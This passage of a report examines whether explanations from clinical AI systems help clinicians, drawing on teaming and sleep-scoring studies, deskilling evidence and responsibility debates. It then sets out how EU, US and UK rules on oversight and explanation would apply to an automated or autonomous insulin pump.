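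*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* did use SAGAT, but in the video game Minecraft. Each participant worked with a software teammate to make a house. The software collected materials and made parts, but only the person could build. Every participant worked under three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase stating what the software was doing, and the full decision tree the software used to choose its actions, with the current branch highlighted.

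In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each condition, and the researchers stopped the game every two minutes to ask questions. Explanations made no significant difference to perception, probably because participants could already see the software's view of the game. The phrase and the tree both improved comprehension, but only the tree improved people's ability to predict what the software would do next.

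In the second experiment, 30 people played the game, and the researchers timed how long each team took to finish the house. They divided the players into 13 novices and 17 experts based on how fast each player had built the house alone.

| | Short phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (first experiment) | Better than no explanation | Better than no explanation |
| Prediction (first experiment) | No significant gain | Better than no explanation |
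| Novices' building time (second experiment) | Faster than with no explanation | No gain, and slower than with the phrase |

Experts were slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the software showed both its own plan and its guess about what they were doing. The researchers suggest that experts could already anticipate what a cooperative teammate would do, so reading about its plan took them more time than it saved. Yet both novices and experts rated the software with the decision tree as more intelligent than the software without one.

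The tree gave people the best awareness but did not make anyone faster. The two results are only indirectly linked, because the researchers measured awareness in one group and speed in another to keep the interruptions from affecting the building. They also sorted the players into novices and experts after seeing a split in the building times, so the difference between novices and experts needs confirming.

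These experiments were not clinical, so their results may not all apply in a hospital. The tree had only four possible outcomes and described the software exactly, while a clinical model may be far more complex and its explanation only approximate. The software was also designed to be helpful, so experts could save time by ignoring its explanations. A clinician who did the same with the insulin pump might miss the rare case in which it is wrong about the patient. Even so, reading an explanation probably takes clinicians' attention away from the task too, and the most informative display may not be the best one to use while working.

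### When an explanation should appear

If reading explanations during a task burdens clinicians, designers could provide them at another time. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* with professionals who look for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. Eight scorers with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics marked arousals in about three hours of sleep from each of four patients.

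The scorers had the AI's suggestions from the start for two patients' recordings. They marked the other two recordings by hand, then reviewed them with the AI's help. In each pair, one recording came with suggestions alone, and the other also came with the model's confidence, its threshold for reporting an arousal and charts of the signals that had influenced the model. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and both missed and false arousals lower them.

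| AI help | Explanations | Median time | Scorers' average with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | No | 18 minutes | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| From the start | Yes | 36 minutes | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| As a later check | No | 38 minutes | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| As a later check | Yes | 66 minutes | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved scorers' performance by about 30% when the AI served as a later check. That figure comes from dividing the scorers' results by the AI's own, which gives about 0.90 with explanations and 0.69 without. The scorers' average rose by only about 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. The rest of the 30% came from the AI doing worse on the recording that was shown with explanations. Each condition used a different patient, so nobody can tell how much of the 13% gain came from the explanations and how much from the recording. When the AI's help was available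 from the start, the scorers' average was slightly lower with explanations.

The evidence for delaying the AI's help is somewhat better. Doctors mainly use the number of arousals per hour, and scorers undercounted it by about 24 percentage points less when they used the AI as a later check. Explanations had no significant effect on the count. But the two timings were tested on different patients, which may explain some of the difference.

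The benefit also depends on whose judgement counts as correct. The scores in the table are measured against annotations from the clinic that supplied the AI's training data. For the two recordings first marked by hand, Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from the scorers' unaided work and the clinic's annotations. Against that consensus, the scorers averaged 0.57 both before and after the AI's help. With that help, they found more of the real arousals but also accepted more false ones. Even with explanations, half of them did not delete any marks during the review. The researchers conclude that, on average, the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones.

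In the session where the AI's suggestions came without explanations, one scorer finished in five minutes by checking only the moments the AI had flagged. This scorer's count was the most accurate in that condition because the AI happened to do well on that recording. A scorer who worked this way would miss every arousal that the AI missed.

Most scorers preferred to have the AI's help from the start, which was also faster. Explanations roughly doubled the time whether or not the help came from the start, though the study required participants to engage with them. Participants sped up once they were familiar with the format, so clinicians could spend some of the extra time in training, before they use the system on patients.

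Scorers can spend an hour on a recording because the patient's night is already over. A doctor treating falling blood pressure doesn't have that time, but she can still form her own view before seeing the AI's dose, as the doctors in the eye-tracking study did. This takes little extra work because she has to examine the patient anyway. It would then make sense to show her detailed explanations during the emergency only when her dose and the AI's differ enough to matter, and leave the rest for review afterward. This would save time, but she would not see an explanation at the time if she and the AI had made the same mistake.

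### Whether the skill to judge an explanation lasts

Forming a view first protects patients only while the clinician's judgment remains sound. Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they no longer use, and a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that this could happen with medical AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to Sánchez, the share of unassisted examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI routinely.

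The study compared periods before and after the AI was introduced, and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without it. Patients or working conditions may also have changed between the periods. Sánchez cautions that such evidence cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is.

AI can still help patients while it is in use. Sánchez also reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which it raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The concern is what happens when the system is unavailable or wrong.

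The colonoscopy study measured how well doctors found adenomas without help, not how well they judged the AI's suggestions. These skills may not decline together. A doctor who uses the AI every day gets less practice at searching unaided but plenty at deciding whether a marked spot is an adenoma. She might remain good at rejecting false marks while getting worse at noticing what the software has missed. In intensive care, a nurse who no longer sets insulin rates could likewise lose her sense of what rate is normal for a patient, which she needs to recognise a bad dose when the explanation for it is plausible.

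Clinicians are unlikely to notice such a decline in themselves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a doctor would need records of about 825 unassisted colonoscopies from before the change and 825 from after it. A hospital can detect the decline sooner by pooling results from many doctors, but only if some of them still work without the AI.

Regular sessions without AI would keep doctors in practice and provide those records, but patients examined in them would not benefit from the software. If the randomised trial's results applied, doctors would find adenomas in about 14 fewer of every 100 such patients. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without AI. For insulin, a hospital could do this without risk to patients in a simulation suite, where nurses would set the rate by hand in some cases and supervise a faulty pump in others.

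## Whether a clinician who cannot understand a system can be responsible for it

The experiments give hospitals little reason to assume that clinicians will catch an AI system's errors, yet a clinician still signs for the treatment. Whether that is fair depends partly on what "responsible" means. A nurse may have a duty to watch an insulin pump. If the pump harms the patient, she may deserve blame, her professional regulator may call her to account, and a court may order her employer to pay compensation. These don't always go together. For example, she can have a duty to watch the pump without deserving blame for an overdose that nobody in her position could have detected.

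### What a clinician can answer for

On one view, clinicians can be responsible only for outputs they can understand and contest. Philosophers since Aristotle have held that people deserve blame for an action only if they had some control over it and some knowledge of what they were doing. When an opaque system recommends a dose, the doctor has formal control because she can refuse it. But if she can't tell a good dose from a bad one, she has no basis for deciding when to refuse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a machine they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

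Clinicians' ignorance of a system can also become an excuse. In Dutch interviews that Mingels and colleagues reanalysed, an AI expert worried that a doctor whose model had failed could simply say that she had used the model. If nobody expects her to understand the model, that answer is hard to fault, and no one will account to the patient for what happened.

The opposing view is that a clinician acts responsibly if she uses a well-tested tool within its limits, while developers and hospitals are responsible for the rest. The University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* summarises a version of this argument by Melissa McCradden, who researches AI ethics, and Ian Stedman, a lawyer. They argue that a good clinical decision must advance the goals of care and be legally defensible, and that neither requires an explanation of the individual prediction. The law has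 traditionally judged a decision by all the evidence and resources the clinician had, in light of the patient's situation, and an AI output is one of these.

A doctor who gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert can defend her decision by pointing to the patient's fever and falling blood pressure, the danger of waiting, and the alert's record at her hospital. She doesn't need to know why the score was 0.62 rather than 0.55. If the alert were her only evidence, a chart of the five factors that contributed most to the score would add little to her defence. McCradden and Stedman also warn that giving the output more weight draws attention away from the patient's wishes and circumstances.

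Dekker (2022), in *The Impact of Explainable Machine Learning on Innovation in Healthcare*, specifies what a clinician should know about a system she cannot understand. For a tool that diagnoses skin disease, she should know how accurate it is, whose skin its developers trained and tested it on, and whether it does worse for some patients. She can then decide whether to use it for a particular patient, even if nobody can explain how it reaches its answers.

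Dekker also objects to compulsory explanation on commercial grounds. Developers often protect their models as trade secrets, and she argues that having to disclose how a model works would make them less willing to invest. But she accepts that a company could show a regulator how its model works while keeping this from competitors. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to prevent every outsider from inspecting a system, particularly if the developer is supposed to be responsible for its faults.

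The disagreement is smaller than it looks when the AI only gives advice. A doctor can reasonably be held responsible for relying on a model with a type of patient it was never tested on, but not for a fault hidden inside it. This division of responsibility works only if somebody has told her the model's limits, and if the developer and the hospital are held responsible for the faults she couldn't see.

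A defence based on weighing all the evidence works less well for a system that acts on its own. Dekker, McCradden and Stedman all assume that the AI's output will be one piece of evidence among several. But an autonomous insulin pump changes the dose itself, and the nurse decides only whether to let it continue. If it adjusts the rate every five minutes, she makes that decision 144 times in a twelve-hour shift, nearly always by doing nothing. The defence can hardly cover decisions that she had no occasion to consider.

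### Who staff expect to take the blame

Staff at the English hospital that Sujan and colleagues studied doubted that others would share responsibility when a system failed. One nurse imagined appearing before a coroner because a pump had stopped delivering noradrenaline, a drug that keeps up blood pressure, and the patient had died. "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?" she asked. She pointed out that it would still be her patient and her professional registration. A technology developer also thought clinicians would bear responsibility almost by default unless they could prove otherwise.

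Several participants expected AI to make investigations easier, because a pump can log every reading and rate change, while people forget and leave gaps in their notes. Others worried that a nurse could look careless when investigators compared her incomplete notes with the machine's complete log. The manufacturer would also have to help interpret the data, and some participants feared that it might delay an investigation to protect its reputation, or withhold valuable training data until a court demanded them.

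In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, most participants agreed that clinicians should ultimately answer for patient outcomes, but they disagreed about how much responsibility developers and hospitals should share. One doctor acknowledged signing the treatment orders but wondered how much of the blame for wrong advice should fall on the developer.

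Most of the Dutch clinicians said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess an AI system themselves, so they had to trust its developers and the boards that approve systems for use in hospitals. One said that doctors would not understand everything about AI and would not have to. Another saw no clear guidance on when a tool had been tested well enough to rely on, and so wanted something like the phases of drug trials.

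Doctors routinely trust specialists and laboratories, but Mingels and colleagues found that the support behind that trust was missing for AI systems. Clinicians reported unclear legal rules, no standard training and little guidance from their organisations on what to do when an output was uncertain or wrong. The researchers call the capacity to respond "response-ability" and argue that a hospital can assign responsibility to a clinician without giving her that capacity. The interviews covered only eight clinicians, all in specialist centres, and the original questions concerned information needs, so the findings show how this can happen but not how often. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) similarly reports that trust depended on local validation, institutional endorsement and clear accountability as well as on explanations.

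Without guidance, some clinicians experiment. One Dutch clinician would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment. This is a sensible way to learn how a model behaves. But if the doctor then bases treatment on the altered output, she is using the model in a way nobody has tested, and the developer could fairly say that she went outside its limits.

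In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, staff also insisted on being able to override AI recommendations. In its survey, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. Being able to override a recommendation makes it easier to hold clinicians responsible, but it protects patients only if clinicians know when to do it.

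### European Union

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current text.

Article 13 requires makers to design a system so that hospitals, as its users, can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of patients, which could include septic patients on steroids for an insulin pump. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable".

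Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The maker must supply it in such a way that they can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use it, or override its output
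- intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state

Neither article requires a system to give a reason for each output. A doctor could "interpret" a sepsis score of 0.62 by knowing what it means and how often such scores are right, without knowing which readings produced it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* similarly concludes that the Act requires documentation and information for users, but not XAI tools. The articles require some understanding, but more of the system's abilities and limits than of its reasoning.

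The requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act are also addressed to the maker. If a nurse couldn't have noticed that a pump was failing, Article 14 gives investigators a reason to examine the pump's design before they examine her conduct. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The weakest of Article 14's requirements is probably awareness of automation bias, since the drivers who learned the limits of their partly self-driving car still stopped watching the road.

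#### Which devices, and when

These duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside organisation called a notified body to assess that device. This includes most AI medical devices, such as diagnostic imaging and decision support software, but may exclude some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves.

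The duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. They will apply to stand-alone systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says that the industry body had asked for medical devices to be regulated only under device law, an exemption that makers of industrial machinery obtained but makers of medical devices did not.

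Even after August 2028, the duties may not apply in full to every device. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which parts of Articles 13 and 14 need not apply because device law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, so a hospital could still be using an exempt pump in the 2030s. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

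#### What a patient can ask

Article 86 gives rights to patients, not clinicians. A person who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, so a hospital could comply without explaining the model's computation.

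The right in Article 86 covers only systems on the Annex III list. That list includes software for emergency triage but not systems that are high-risk solely because they are medical devices, so a patient harmed by an insulin pump couldn't use the right. The omnibus postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself, so the right has little practical effect before December 2027.

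Data protection law may entitle some patients to an explanation. Lawyers had long disagreed over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains such a right. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person subject to a fully automated decision can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough. Whether an insulin adjustment counts as such a decision is unsettled.

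None of these rules determines who pays compensation. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It also lets a court presume a product defective if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A patient may therefore win a case against the manufacturer without anyone explaining the model, which gives some legal support to the claim that developers are responsible for the rest.

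### United States

American law comes closest to requiring that clinicians understand a recommendation, but only as a condition of an exemption. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software is not considered a medical device and so does not need FDA clearance. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a professional's decisions, and enable her to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

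Software that fails this test is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device. In effect, the statute lets makers choose between giving clinicians enough information to check a recommendation and submitting to the FDA's checks. Supporters of explanation and supporters of testing can both cite the statute in support of their position.

The FDA's guidance on decision support, completed in 2022 and revised in January 2026, describes what a clinician needs for such a review. The FDA asks for the software's purpose, its inputs, a plain-language account of its method and data, its validation results, and relevant details about the individual patient, such as missing data. This is closer to the information Dekker wanted than to a SHAP chart. The 2026 revision is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

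Software for time-critical decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because the clinician may have no time to review its basis. The FDA therefore concludes that urgent software needs more outside scrutiny. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, however, clinicians rated explainability lower in the scenario of emergency triage under time pressure, although they still rated it highly. They may have accepted that nobody reads explanations in an emergency. The FDA's response is safer, because if a clinician can't check a recommendation, somebody else needs to have checked it.

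### United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of Articles 13 and 14. AI devices come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which do not require explanations of individual outputs. In 2024 the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published non-binding transparency principles for machine learning devices with the FDA and Health Canada. The principles define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The phrase "when available" implies that for some devices no account of the logic will exist.

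In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare, so this position may change. Hospitals in England already have their own duties. Sujan's group point to two clinical risk management standards. DCB 0129 requires manufacturers of health software to identify and control hazards, and DCB 0160 requires the same of the organisations that use it. A hospital that installed a pump without considering how one nurse could supervise twelve infusions would struggle to show that it had met DCB 0160.

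English negligence law broadly supports McCradden and Stedman. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of her colleagues would have done the same, provided that their practice withstands logical analysis. A court could accept that it is reasonable for doctors to follow a validated system they can't explain. It could also find the practice illogical if the only evidence for the system were the manufacturer's own figures, as with the sepsis program that did much worse at the University of Michigan's hospital than its manufacturer had reported. Courts have had little opportunity to apply these principles to AI, so clinicians can't yet be sure when following such a system would be negligent.

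### The insulin pump under these rules

If people wrote all the rules that the automated pump follows, its software probably isn't an "AI system" under the EU AI Act, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. Articles 13 and 14 then wouldn't apply, even though the pump starts an infusion without anyone's approval. They would apply if the pump used a learned model to predict when its standard protocol will fail.

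The autonomous pump learns how a patient responds and adjusts the dose, so it would almost certainly be an AI system. EU device law puts treatment devices that act on their own measurements in its highest risk class, so a notified body would have to assess the pump.

| Rule | What it mainly demands | Automated pump | Autonomous pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Articles 13 and 14 | Information, an understanding of the system's limits, and the power to intervene | Apply only if the software infers its outputs | Apply from 2 August 2028, unless exempted |
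| EU Article 86 | An explanation for the patient | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| US condition of independent review | The means to check the basis of a recommendation | Gives no exemption, because the pump is a device | Gives no exemption, because the pump is a device |
| MHRA principles | Information, without legal force | Relevant if the pump uses machine learning | Relevant |

In the United States, the result would differ if a company sold only software that suggested a rate for the nurse to set. Such software might qualify for the exemption if it used occasional laboratory glucose results, the decision was not urgent, and the nurse could review the basis of each suggestion. The FDA's guidance treats a single laboratory result as medical information but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a signal, so software that used the monitor's readings would not qualify, however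 well it explained its suggestions.

At the autonomous stage, the European power to intervene requires careful design. A stop button that only cut off the insulin would not leave the patient in the "safe state" that Article 14 describes, so the pump would have to keep delivering insulin at a safe rate until somebody took over. The nurse would also need to know when to press the button, so she would still have to understand the pump's limits. She could do that without knowing how the model works, if she knew that the model is unreliable for patients on steroids and the screen showed whether this patient's steroid was on record.

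Whether the nurse who imagined the coroner's court is responsible therefore depends on what warning the pump gave and whether she had time to act on it. If she dismissed a clear warning without looking, she bears some responsibility, whether or not she understood the model. If the pump failed without any sign she could have recognised, the manufacturer should be held responsible for the design. If the warning sounded while she was dealing with eleven other infusions, the hospital that gave her that workload should have to explain why it counted her as a safeguard.
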